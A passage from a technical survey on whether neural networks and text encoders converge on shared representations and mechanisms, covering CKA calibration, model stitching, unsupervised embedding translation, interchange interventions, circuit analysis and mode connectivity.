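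*From Plato to Aristotle*, a reply from October 2026, argues that the rescoring can remove a real trend in CKA because it calibrates the best score over many layers. Suppose one pair of layers scores 0.50 with a chance level of 0.10, and another scores 0.45 with a chance level of 0.40. The best real score is 0.50 and the best shuffled score is about 0.40, so the calibrated score is (0.50 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40) = 0.17. Calibrating the first pair alone would give 0.44. If larger models have more layers with a high chance level, their calibrated scores fall even if their best-matching layers are as similar as those of smaller models.

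For the LLaMA-1 language models, calibration changed the trend in CKA with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. The paper predicted this drop from each model's features separately. When it compared fixed middle or final layers using Huh and colleagues' preprocessing, calibrated CKA kept the direction of its original trend with language-model size. Gröger and colleagues' procedure still controls false positives, so their warning about raw scores stands. But the loss of the CKA trend isn't good evidence that models fail to converge globally.

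*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* argues for global convergence in a different sense. It compares minimum spanning trees, which connect all the items with the smallest total link length, and finds that they also become more alike. But every such tree links each item to its nearest neighbour. *From Plato to Aristotle* calculates that these links make up about 88% of the links that vision and language models share, so the result mostly repeats the one for neighbour overlap with *k* = 1.

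### Larger collections and newer models

In a collection of only 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours are about 1% of the collection and may share little more than a broad topic with it. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) compared DINOv2 with the language model OpenLLaMA by finding the neighbours of the same images and captions in much larger collections.

| Collection | Overlap, *k* = 10 | Overlap, *k* = 1 |
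|---|---|---|
| 1,024 pairs | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million pairs | 0.008 | 0.001 |

Overlap stayed stable as the collection grew when *k* was kept at 1% of its size. Pairs of models of the same kind, such as two vision models, also kept their overlap at a fixed *k*, so a larger collection doesn't by itself eliminate agreement. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text models agree on broad categories but arrange the items within a category differently. A vision model might match a car with others in the same pose, while a language model matches it with others of the same make.

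The overlap of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times chance, whereas the overlap of 0.135 was about 14 times chance. Koepke and colleagues reply that two identical representations would agree at every scale, so beating chance is not enough to show convergence. *From Plato to Aristotle* also attributes at least part of the drop to the finer scale of the comparison. If this is right, the neighbourhoods that survived Gröger and colleagues' rescoring are local only relative to a small collection.

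Two further results weaken the original trend. Alignment stopped rising with language-model strength among more recent models, and it fell when images could have several valid captions or captions could have several valid images. Huh and colleagues had warned that their argument requires records that correspond one to one, but an image can't easily convey a belief in freedom of speech, and a caption leaves out most of what is in a picture. They found that more detailed captions improved alignment, but Koepke and colleagues report that such captions didn't produce agreement at the fine scale.

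This evidence is indirect for language encoders. Two text encoders take the same input, so there is no loss of information like that between an image and its caption, and their representations may well be more similar. But a trend across models doesn't guarantee that any two of them are interchangeable, and an overlap of 0.16 would be far too low to justify replacing one search encoder with another.

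### What the models would be converging on

Even strong alignment wouldn't show that the shared structure is a model of reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points to the disjunction problem from the philosophy of mind. If a vector responds both to dogs and to things that usually appear with dogs, correlations alone can't determine which it represents. Two encoders could match because they picked up the same accidental correlation in their training data. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings align but objects to the proposed endpoint, a probability distribution over events in the world. It argues that representations couldn't converge to such a distribution because the distribution is not itself a representation.

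The identifiability theorems don't fill this gap because they apply to models that assign probabilities to the same set of outputs, which a vision model and a language model generally don't. *From Plato to Aristotle* proves a result closer to this case, for a simplified model of contrastive learning with finitely many items. With enough data, two learners with different contrastive objectives put the distances between items in the same order but don't learn the same distances, because each objective applies a different increasing function to the same underlying relation. This would explain why neighbours match better than distances do. The paper's tests confirmed its main predictions within the simplified model, but several of its predictions failed for trained networks that didn't meet the model's assumptions.

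## Whether shared representations show a shared mechanism

Two encoders can represent texts in similar arrangements but compute those arrangements differently. They share a mechanism if they follow the same causal steps from input to output, which researchers can test by changing the models' internal states. If a state in one model records a particular step, changing it should change that model's output in a predictable way. If the other model shares the mechanism, the corresponding change there should have the corresponding effect.

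In the earlier example of two sentiment networks, one identifies what each negation applies to, so it has an internal state recording that "not" applies to "dull" in "not a dull moment". Replacing that state with the corresponding one from "a dull moment" should make the network label "not a dull moment" as negative. The other network only adds up positive and negative words. It has no such state, so the same intervention can't be made on it, however similar the two networks' vectors are on ordinary reviews.

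### Stitching two networks together

Stitching goes one step beyond comparing vectors, because it checks whether one network can use another's representation:

1. Cut two trained networks at a chosen layer.
2. Run the inputs through the early layers of the first network, the front model.
3. Pass the resulting vectors through a connector, usually an affine map, into the later layers of the second network, the end model.
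4. Keep both networks frozen and train only the connector.
5. Measure the combined network's error on new examples and subtract the end model's own error. The difference is the stitching penalty.

The connector has to be simple, because a powerful one could learn the task by itself. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, tested their connectors by using an untrained network as the front model. The penalty was high, especially at later layers, so the connectors were not learning the task by themselves. Fine-tuning all the later layers instead could give similar results whether the front model was trained or random.

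The penalties were small when the front model was trained. Image classifiers that differed only in their random seed and training sample could use each other's early layers, up to any depth, and error rose by at most about 3 percentage points. When early layers from networks trained without labels replaced those of networks trained with labels, error rose by at most 5 points. In one such comparison, CKA varied from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, while the penalty never exceeded 3 points. Stitching can also show that one representation is better than another. For example, early layers trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on only 10,000.

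Bansal and colleagues conclude that successful networks learn roughly the same internal representations. They see it as an advantage that stitching ignores whatever the task doesn't need. For example, adding columns of random numbers to a representation lowers CKA, but a connector can discard them.

### Fitting the connector to the task or to the representation

Csiszárik and colleagues compared two ways of fitting the connector. Direct matching uses least squares to map the front model's vectors onto the end model's, and runs the end model's later layers only afterwards, to test the result. Task-loss matching runs the connector's output through those later layers during training and adjusts the connector until the final predictions match the end model's.

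They tested task-loss matching and direct matching on pairs of image networks with different seeds. On ResNet-20, task-loss matching almost fully preserved accuracy at most layers and kept 80% of it even at the worst layer. Direct matching also did well at many layers, but accuracy collapsed at several others. Task-loss training was most stable when it started from the least-squares solution.

The small encoders from earlier sections show why a good match between vectors doesn't guarantee a working network, or the reverse. Suppose the end model is encoder A followed by a classifier that uses A's weak sentiment column. If the front model is encoder B, which has no linear information about sentiment, direct matching reproduces 99% of A's variance, but the classifier does no better than chance. If the front model has only a sentiment column, direct matching reproduces only 1% of A's variance,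 yet every prediction is right.

Csiszárik and colleagues found the same in practice, as their stitched networks all performed well but had different CKA values. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) does show some theoretical connection, because the agreement between two models' tables of similarities can bound the error after stitching.

### What the stitching loss measures

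Almudévar and Ortega give the task-loss version an exact interpretation. Let *Z₁* and *Z₂* be the representations of the front and end models, *h₂* the end model's later layers, *s* a connector and *Y* the label. Then

$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z_2\to Y\mid Z_1)=\max\Big(0,\;\inf_s\,\text{loss}\big(h_2(s(Z_1))\big)-\text{loss}\big(h_2(Z_2)\big)\Big)$$

The left side is the usable information about the label that the end model's representation adds to the front model's. If the end model has a log loss of 0.30 bits and the best stitched network has 0.42, the end model's representation adds 0.12 bits. If the stitched network has a lower log loss than the end model, the end model's representation adds nothing.

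The result follows almost directly from the choice of predictors, which are *h₂* itself and *h₂* after a permitted connector. It is useful mainly because it shows that stitching measures information about a label and needs to be tested in both directions. Suppose the task is to predict a star rating from one to four, with all four equally common. One encoder records the exact rating and the other records only whether it is above two. The first can feed the second's output layers without losing accuracy. When the second feeds the first's output layers, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. Almudévar and Ortega tested image networks and found that the two directions often gave nearly equal results but differed widely in many pairs.

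Even a perfect result in both directions does not show how either network predicts the label, because two networks that always predict it correctly have no usable information to add to each other, whatever cues they use.

### Networks that use different cues

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, stitched together networks that demonstrably use different cues. The images were handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. In the main dataset, each digit has its own background colour, so either shape or colour is enough to identify it. They trained one network on digits with random background colours, which forced it to use shape, and another on images labelled by colour, which made shape useless.

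Stitching the colour network into the shape network gave higher accuracy at every layer than the shape network had on its own. Some information about shape could have leaked through the colour network, so a further test used a front model trained on plain patches of colour, with no digits. When this model was stitched into a network trained on grey digits, the combined network classified the patches with 100% accuracy at every layer. The digit network's accuracy on its own task was 99.0%.

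They then tried larger networks, a different kind of data, and no front model. The "noise" consists of random vectors scattered around one random centre per class. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and the stylised version removes local texture as a clue. The figures are the percentage of correct answers at each connector position. The last column gives the end model's own accuracy, measured on ordinary photographs in the first row and on its own task in the others.

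| Front model → end model | Before block 1 | Before block 3 | Before block 5 | Before final classifier | End model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet → stylised ImageNet | 58.4 | 61.5 | 70.4 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
| Stylised ImageNet → ImageNet | 10.6 | 17.6 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet (ten classes) → birdsong | 15.4 | 25.0 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| Noise → ImageNet | 4.8 | 96.6 | 100 | 100 | 76.1 |

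Smith and colleagues suggest that stitching succeeds mainly because the front model has already sorted its inputs into clusters by class. Some linear algebra supports this. Put the centres of *K* clusters into the columns of a matrix *M*, and choose for each class any vector that the end model labels correctly, as the columns of *T*. If the centres are linearly independent, the map

$$W=TM^{+}$$

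sends every centre exactly to its chosen vector. Ten random centres in a space of several hundred dimensions are almost always independent. When Smith and colleagues scattered the noise more widely around the centres, so that the clusters overlapped, stitching accuracy fell.

The same explanation fits an earlier result. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that late layers of one network could feed into much earlier layers of another with little loss, although those early layers normally receive far less processed input. They suspected that the connector was producing vectors that happen to work in the end model, rather than the kind that model usually receives.

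For text encoders, the problem is worst when there are few possible labels. A connector between two sentiment classifiers only has to map its inputs to two suitable points. The problem is less serious for a language model that predicts the next token, because tens of thousands of tokens can't all have independent centres in a space of a few thousand dimensions.

### A stricter form of stitching

In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) try to fix the method by changing the connector's training examples. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until the front model represents it almost exactly as it does the original. The result keeps the cues the front model uses but may lack everything else. The connector is then trained to reproduce the end model's own response to these altered images.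 If the end model relies on other cues, it will respond to them quite differently than to the originals, and the connector will learn a mapping that fails on ordinary images.

The hardest case was a front model trained on images with one added pixel whose colour revealed the class. Without the pixel, this network did hardly better than chance, yet ordinary stitching into a normal classifier still gave high agreement in the deep layers. With the altered images, agreement dropped to chance. Agreement fell less for a front model trained without labels, and less again for one that differed only in its seed, as one would hope.

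The method works only if the targets come from the end model. When the targets were the true labels, the altered images made little difference, because the front model doesn't distinguish them from the originals. Athanasiadis and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and they acknowledge that there is no independent measure of functional similarity to check the scores against. The method would be harder to apply to text, because words can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixels can.

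### Translating between encoders without paired texts

All the connectors so far learn from labels or from examples that both models have processed. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method, vec2vec, that uses neither. It is trained to translate one text encoder's vectors into another's, using a million vectors from each encoder, with the two sets computed from different texts.

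It sends both sets of vectors through small networks into a common space and out again. Training combines four goals:

- A second set of networks tries to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, and the translator learns to fool it.
- A vector that enters the common space and returns to its own encoder's space should come back unchanged.
- A vector translated into the other encoder's space and back should also come back unchanged.
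- Translation should preserve the dot products between texts.

Jha and colleagues translated a vector and checked whether, among 8,192 candidates, the target encoder's vector for the same text was closest to the translation. They trained the translator on questions and Wikipedia passages, then tested it on similar texts and on medical records.

| Source → target | Similar texts, no translation | Similar texts, vec2vec | Medical records, vec2vec |
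|---|---|---|---|
| Granite → GTR | 0% | 99% | 60% |
| Granite → GTE | 0% | 95% | 8% |
| GTR → E5 | 0% | 84% | 1% |
| E5 → GTR | 0% | 82% | 1% |
| GTE → Stella | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GTE, Stella and E5 are all built on BERT, and their vectors are compatible enough that a search finds the right text at least 99% of the time without translation. These three encoders make up six of the 20 ordered pairs in the study. The other 14 pairs are a better test of translation, and on them vec2vec found the right text 82% to 100% of the time. On medical records, the rate for those 14 pairs fell to between 1% and 60%, still far above the chance rate of about 0.01%. The rate for translation to and from CLIP, an encoder trained partly on images, ranged from 0% to 72%.

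The cosine similarities that Jha and colleagues report are a poor measure of whether a translation succeeds. Vec2vec reached 0.87 when translating from Granite to GTE. A baseline with access to the candidate vectors reached 0.85 but found the right text 0% of the time.

*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) achieved similar or better alignment with a linear map. The method groups each encoder's vectors into clusters, then pairs clusters across the two spaces by comparing how similar each one is to the other clusters in its own space. It uses the paired centres as landmarks to match the remaining vectors roughly, fits a rotation, and refines the map repeatedly. It needs about 60,000 vectors instead of two million and runs on an ordinary processor.

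These results are better evidence of shared geometry than successful stitching is. A translator trained without paired examples or labels can use only the overall arrangement of each collection, and it has to find individual texts, not just the right class, so the arrangements must be both detailed and similar. This also poses a practical risk, because someone who steals a database of vectors can translate them into the space of a known encoder. For some pairs of encoders, Jha and colleagues recovered some information from as many as 80% of a sample of company emails this way.

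But vec2vec compares only the encoders' final vectors. Training teaches these encoders to place texts of similar meaning close together, so any network that succeeds should produce a similar arrangement, however it processes the text. The failures on medical records also show that a translation learned on one kind of text may not work on another.

### Two ways to add on a clock

Modular addition gives a clear case of similar representations with different mechanisms. The task is to add two numbers and keep the remainder, as on a clock, where 9 + 11 gives 8. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that small networks learn to place the numbers around a circle but can then add them using different algorithms.

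On a 12-hour clock, the number *a* sits at the angle *θ_a* = 30° × *a*. A network that uses the Clock algorithm adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates:

$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b)=\cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b-\sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

The Pizza algorithm takes the average of the two points instead, which is

$$\cos\!\Big(\frac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\Big)\Big(\cos\frac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2},\;\sin\frac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2}\Big)$$

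For 3 and 5 the average lies at 120°, and for 9 and 11 it lies at 300°. These two points are on the same line through the centre, and both sums give 8 on the clock. Each answer has its own line, so the network can compute the answer from the line on which the average falls.

The algorithms differ on pairs of numbers that are opposite each other on the circle. For example, 1 and 7 also add up to 8, but their average is the centre of the circle, which lies on every line. A Pizza network needs additional circles with different spacings to find the sum of such a pair, while a Clock network handles it like any other pair. Zhong and colleagues found the Pizza in networks whose attention weights they held constant, and the Clock in networks with ordinary attention.

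If both networks use the same circle, any measure that compares their number vectors will give a perfect match. The difference appears only in the later steps, or in how the strength of the output varies with the distance between the two numbers.

### Shared dynamics with different geometry

The opposite can also happen. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 recurrent networks on each of three tasks, varying their design, activation function, size and seed. Recurrent networks update an internal state at each step of their input. In one task, the network received three streams of occasional +1 and −1 signals and had to keep reporting the latest signal in each.

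SVCCA grouped the networks by design and activation function, which suggests they solve the task differently. To study the computation itself, the researchers looked for fixed points, which are states that stay the same unless a new signal arrives. A typical network had eight stable ones, one for each combination of three remembered signals, and unstable ones between them that steer the state from one memory to another. The researchers nudged the state away from each fixed point 100 times, recorded where it settled, and drew the results as a graph. The graphs were very similar across all the designs.

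In another task, the average canonical correlation between an untrained network and a trained one could be higher than that between two trained networks with different activation functions. The score reflected the activation function more than what the networks had learned.

The dynamics agree only up to a point. In a task that required adding up a noisy signal, simple recurrent networks stored the total along one direction, while more complex designs spread it over several. Maheswaranathan and colleagues also discarded some networks (fewer than 10%) because they had an unusual number of fixed points, which meant the graphs weren't comparable. Whether two networks share a mechanism therefore depends partly on how detailed the description is.

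### Simple features take up more variance

A feature's variance is a poor guide to its importance, partly because of how training shapes representations. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report several features of the same input. Even when a network reported all of them equally well, simple or early-learned features took up more of the variance in its representations than complex or late-learned ones.

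If topic is simple while sentiment and formality are complex, the result could be a pair like encoders A and B, whose CKA would be close to 1 even though half of what they encode would differ.

### Swapping internal states between models

Interchange interventions test mechanisms more directly. A researcher runs one model on two inputs, copies part of the internal state from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes as predicted. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) extends this method to pairs of models.

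The states of two models have different coordinates, so each model gets its own learned rotation (with a scale factor), *Q₁* or *Q₂*. The rotations should move the information that affects the output into the first few coordinates. If *h₁* is the state to be changed, *h₂* is the state from the other model, and *D* selects those first coordinates, the new state is

$$h_1'=Q_1^{-1}\big[(I-D)\,Q_1h_1+D\,Q_2h_2\big]$$

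The first term keeps the rest of model 1's state, and the second inserts the selected part of model 2's. Model 1 then continues from *h₁′*. Training adjusts only the rotations, so that the outputs after swaps match the predicted ones. It includes swaps in both directions and swaps within each model. The swaps within each model discourage the rotations from relying on information that the model itself doesn't use. The final score is the accuracy on new swaps in the direction where it is lowest.

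One of Grant's tasks is counting. The model reads some object tokens and a trigger, then must produce the same number of response tokens and stop. Suppose model 1 has read five objects and model 2 has read two. We replace model 1's count with model 2's, then show model 1 one more object and the trigger. If both models keep a running count and the swap has transferred it, model 1 should produce three responses. If model 1 still uses its old count, it will produce six. A trial counts as correct only if every token that the task determines is right.

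Swaps worked well between pairs of GRUs, a type of recurrent network, that differed only in their seed. They worked poorly between a GRU and a two-layer Transformer, although the hidden states of these two were fairly similar by CKA and RSA. Earlier research showed that the GRU carries the count forward in its state, while the Transformer recomputes it from the earlier tokens at each step. So although both models count correctly and have states that vary with the count, changing the Transformer's state at one position doesn't change what it computes at the next.

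Stitching would not have detected some of this. Stitching two GRUs together gave nearly perfect accuracy even with a rank-2 connector, while Grant's method needed about four dimensions. A connector replaces the whole state, so it needs only one vector that works for each behaviour, and it can use information that the front model never uses.

The method can also target a single kind of information. Grant trained other GRUs to produce the count's remainder after division by four, or the count rounded to the nearest multiple of three. Swapping the number's representation worked within a single network of each type, but less well between networks trained on different tasks.

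A successful swap is evidence that two models share a causal variable at the point where the swap took place. The models may still compute that variable differently, so showing that they share a whole mechanism requires successful swaps at several stages. Restricting the map to rotations matters because a sufficiently flexible map could do some of the computation itself. Grant acknowledges that the method can't guarantee that the selected coordinates exclude irrelevant activity. Most of his models are very small, and his one test on a larger language model compared copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fine-tuned to be toxic or non-toxic. Swaps between toxic copies predicted tokens more accurately than swaps between toxic and non-toxic copies, but swaps between non-toxic copies showed no such advantage.

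### Features and circuits shared by language models

For large language models, most evidence comes from matching smaller parts of the models. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared the activity of individual neurons over 100 million tokens in five GPT-2 models with different seeds. Only 1% to 5% of the neurons consistently responded to the same inputs as a neuron in the other models.

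Single neurons may be the wrong unit of comparison, because a model can spread one feature over many of them. Researchers often use sparse autoencoders instead, which are networks trained to rewrite a model's internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Many of these directions, called features, respond to a recognisable topic or pattern. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired features from different models by how strongly their activity correlates, then compared the paired sets with SVCCA and RSA. The sets were more similar than expected by chance.

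Comparing models by their sparse autoencoder features introduces error because the features depend partly on the autoencoder's random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with different seeds on the same layer of the same Llama model, and only 30% of the features matched. An unmatched feature is therefore weak evidence that two models differ. A matched feature shows that both models respond to the same inputs, but they may still use it differently.

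Comparing circuits comes closer to comparing mechanisms. A circuit is a small set of components that, according to interventions, produces a model's behaviour on a particular task, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked circuits for simple tasks like this in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The components that support each task emerged after similar amounts of training in models of different sizes. The attention heads performing a given function sometimes changed during training, but the overall algorithm stayed the same.

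This is the best evidence here that language models of different sizes can share a mechanism, and comparing the same heads at two points in training could have missed it. But it covers only a few narrow tasks, and the models come from one family with the same training data and nearly the same design. It doesn't show that encoders from different companies, trained on different texts, use the same steps to judge a review's sentiment.

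## Whether shared parameters show a shared mechanism

Encoders can share parameters as well as representations. Two encoders may start from the same checkpoint (a saved set of weights) before fine-tuning, or one encoder may process several languages with the same weights. Some researchers also report common structure in the weights of separately trained networks. These similarities don't by themselves show that the same internal steps are at work, because the same weight can have different effects in two models, or matter in only one of them.

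### Fine-tuning from one checkpoint

One way to compare two models with the same design is to examine the models in between. Given their weights *θ_A* and *θ_B*, the mixtures

$$\theta_\alpha=\alpha\,\theta_A+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_B$$

form a straight line from one model to the other as *α* goes from 0 to 1. The two models are linearly mode connected if the loss, the error that training minimises, stays low along the whole line. The barrier height is the most by which the loss rises above a weighted average of the two ends:

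$$\max_{\alpha}\;\big[L(\theta_\alpha)-\alpha L(\theta_A)-(1-\alpha)L(\theta_B)\big]$$

If both models have a loss of 0.5 and their average has a loss of 0.9, the barrier is at least 0.4.

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) found barriers between some text classifiers fine-tuned from the same checkpoint, whereas earlier studies of image classifiers had found none. It took the BERTs that McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned on MNLI and compared the five best and the five worst on the HANS cases where word overlap misleads. The best models connected well with each other, as did the worst, but there was usually a barrier between a good model and a bad one, even on ordinary MNLI examples.

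They clustered the models by convexity gap, which is the highest barrier between any two points on the line. Suppose the loss starts at 0.5, dips to 0.3 near each end and rises to 0.45 in the middle. The line as a whole has no barrier, but a ridge of 0.15 separates the two dips. The clustering gave two groups. Models in the larger group tended to use shortcuts that depend on sentence structure, while those in the smaller one treated a sentence more like an unordered set of words. On two other tasks, QQP and CoLA, the groups also matched differences in how models handled unusual examples. Longer training didn't generally bring the QQP groups together. Models near the boundary sometimes moved to the larger group, but those deep inside either group moved further in.

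Juneja and colleagues' grouping uses only the weights and the loss on ordinary examples, so it gives some independent support for the earlier description of these BERTs as "generalizing" or "heuristic". But the two groups also differ in ordinary MNLI performance. Plain distance between weights gave similar clusters, so for models with a common starting point, loss barriers may add little information beyond distance.

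The training method matters too. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues trained one model on the same data with six losses. Supervised fine-tuning and two variants that filter or reweight bad solutions changed the weights in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.97). DPO, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another, changed them in a direction orthogonal to that one and produced a loss barrier and a collapse in CKA.

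### What a barrier says about the cues a model uses

*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) links barriers to the cues that models rely on. It defines two models as mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave both models' performance intact. For example, replacing the background of a photograph lowers the performance of a model that uses the background, but not of one that uses the object's shape.

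Lubana and colleagues trained some image classifiers on pictures with a small added box whose position gave away the label, and others on pictures without boxes. Randomising the box's position badly hurt the first kind and didn't affect the second. Curved low-loss paths between the two kinds were easy to find, but straight ones weren't. They conclude that two models use different cues if no straight low-loss path connects them, after allowing for weight changes that don't alter a model's function. A model often stays connected to its starting point during ordinary fine-tuning, so one that has learned a misleading cue may keep it after fine-tuning on clean data.

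Juneja and colleagues' BERTs fit this picture, because HANS rearranges the words of a sentence and one group of models is less sensitive to word order. A barrier suggests that two models use different cues, but a flat path doesn't establish that they use the same ones. "Mechanism" also has a weaker meaning here than in the previous section. The Clock and Pizza networks both depend on the two numbers they add, so they would count as similar even though they add them differently. Lubana and colleagues tested only image models.

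### Fine-tuning can strengthen an existing circuit

Examining the circuit gives more direct evidence. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama-7B keeps track of objects. The model reads a description of what is in seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q, ...") and must complete "Box F contains the".

They found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B by replacing activations along one path at a time and measuring the effect on the answer. They then tested the same heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model. In each test, they replaced the output of all heads outside the circuit with average values, so that those heads could not respond to the particular text.

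| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | (original) | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, through a small add-on | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

The circuit recovers 88% to 97% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy, or about 85% to 96% after correcting for the 14% accuracy expected from guessing. Random sets of heads of the same size scored close to zero. In the arithmetic models, the circuit's 72 heads alone do better than the entire original Llama-7B, so fine-tuning has improved a circuit that already existed. Fine-tuning has also extended the circuit. When Prakash and colleagues searched the two arithmetic models separately, they found circuits of 175 heads that contained most of the original one.

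Further tests showed that the groups of heads had the same roles in all four models. The heads find the object by passing along the position of the right box in the list, instead of its letter or contents. Copying activations from a fine-tuned model into the same places in Llama-7B improved Llama's answers. The copying needed no rotation or other map between the models, so they still used nearly the same coordinates. The evidence covers only one simple task, and it doesn't show whether the feed-forward layers changed, because the tests left them all intact.

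### One encoder for several languages

Users can fine-tune a multilingual encoder on English examples and apply it to another language without further training. *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* (Wu, Conneau and colleagues, 2019) tests how much of the network the languages have to share for this to work. The paper pretrains eight-layer BERT-like encoders on English plus French, Russian or Chinese, and gives each language its own copy of some parts. The table shows the change in score on the other language, averaged over the three pairs. XNLI is a multilingual version of the MNLI task.

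| Separate for each language | XNLI | Finding names | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary only | −1.1 | −2.4 | −0.9 |
| Word vectors and output layer | −4.5 | −4.1 | −1.8 |
| Layers 1–3 | −3.4 | −5.3 | −2.8 |
| Word vectors, output layer and layers 1–3 | −7.8 | −10.0 | −4.3 |
| Layers 1–6 | −22.6 | −38.7 | −17.8 |
| Word vectors, output layer and layers 1–6 | −29.6 | −47.1 | −33.3 |

Cross-lingual transfer depends on shared layers and hardly at all on a shared vocabulary. When languages shared only the last two layers and had separate word vectors, XNLI accuracy was 52% for French, 36% for Russian and 34% for Chinese, compared with 33% for guessing.

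A second experiment by Wu and colleagues is evidence that shared weights are not what makes the languages' representations similar, although the results above could suggest that they are. They trained a separate BERT for each language, with no shared parameters, and found that a rotation could align the models' vectors fairly well. For sentences, they fitted the rotation on only 10,000 translated pairs. CKA between the separate models was only slightly lower than between the two languages of a bilingual model, and the difference shrank for more distant languages. Classifiers built on English vectors also worked on rotated vectors from other languages, though usually less well than with a bilingual model.

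The two experiments are compatible because transfer needs the two languages to use the same coordinates, as well as a similar arrangement of texts. Suppose an encoder gives English texts the vectors of encoder A, and gives their French translations the same vectors with the two columns swapped. CKA between the languages is 1, but a topic classifier that reads the first column in English will read sentiment in French. Training with shared weights puts the two arrangements into the same coordinates, but the arrangements can become similar without shared weights, as the Platonic representation hypothesis would predict.

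### Monolingual models that can use each other's states

Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, repeated the comparison with newer autoregressive models, each trained on a single language. Across 36 language pairs, last-layer CKA on translated sentences averaged 0.78, compared with 0.17 when they shuffled the sentence pairs. For five larger models from different research groups, the figures were 0.71 and 0.18. Similarity rose with the amount of training data and was lower for language pairs with less similar syntax.

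A nearest-neighbour search found the right translation 0.2% of the time with the original vectors and 88.7% of the time after a rotation. It found the right translation only 81.4% of the time after an affine map, even though that map had a smaller average error than the rotation. The accuracy was probably lower because the affine map stretches the space, which changes the angles the search uses.

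They also tested whether one model could use another's internal states. For example, they gave the English model "The capital of France is", took its state at "France", rotated it, and substituted it for the German model's state at another country's name. They counted this as a success if "Paris" became more probable. Across five target languages, the success rate was 66% to 85%, compared with 76% to 98% when the state came from the target model itself and about 50% for random states. Unrotated English states did worse than random ones. They had computed the rotation from whole sentences on other subjects, which makes its success here more convincing.

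Zhou and colleagues describe these successes as flipping the prediction, but a small rise in the probability of "Paris" counts as a success even if the model still prefers the original answer. They also chose the best starting layer for each target language, which probably raises the success rates a little. The experiment is still evidence of more than similarly arranged representations, because the German model's later computation responds to the English state. Like a successful interchange intervention, this suggests a common causal variable (which country the text is about), though not necessarily a common mechanism.

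Shared weights are therefore not necessary for similar representations, and they aren't sufficient for a shared mechanism either. For example, a layer with 100 units could use 50 only for English and the other 50 only for Chinese. Both languages would pass through the same weights, but neither would depend on the units used for the other.

### Reordering the units of a network

Comparing the weights of independently trained encoders is harder because many different sets of weights compute the same function. Take a network with one input *x* and two hidden units:

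$$f(x)=2\max(0,x)+3\max(0,-x)$$

The first unit has an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 2, and the second has an incoming weight of −1 and an outgoing weight of 3. Swapping the order of the units changes the parameters but not the function.

| Network | Unit 1 (in, out) | Unit 2 (in, out) | Output for *x* = 1 | Output for *x* = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 2 | −1, 3 | 2 | 3 |
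| Reordered | −1, 3 | 1, 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Average of the two | 0, 2.5 | 0, 2.5 | 0 | 0 |

The two lists of weights are 3.16 apart, which is large when each has a length of 3.87. Averaging them gives a network that outputs zero for every input. Raw distance between weights is therefore weak evidence about whether independently trained networks share a mechanism. A barrier between them is also weak evidence, since a network can have a barrier with a reordered copy of itself.

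Transformers allow many more such changes, as Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, set out. Attention heads can change places. Within a head, attention depends only on the product of the query weights *W_Q* and the key weights *W_K*, so any invertible matrix *M* cancels out:

$$(W_QM)(W_KM^{-\top})^\top=W_QW_K^\top$$

After a small conversion of the normalisation steps, one can also rotate the vectors passed between layers, as long as every layer's weights are rotated to match.

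### Matching units before merging

*BUMP* (2026) traces the idea of matching units to a 2022 conjecture that independently trained networks become linearly connected once their units are reordered to match. Git Re-Basin supported this in 2023, but only for networks with a particular kind of normalisation and 16 to 32 times the usual width.

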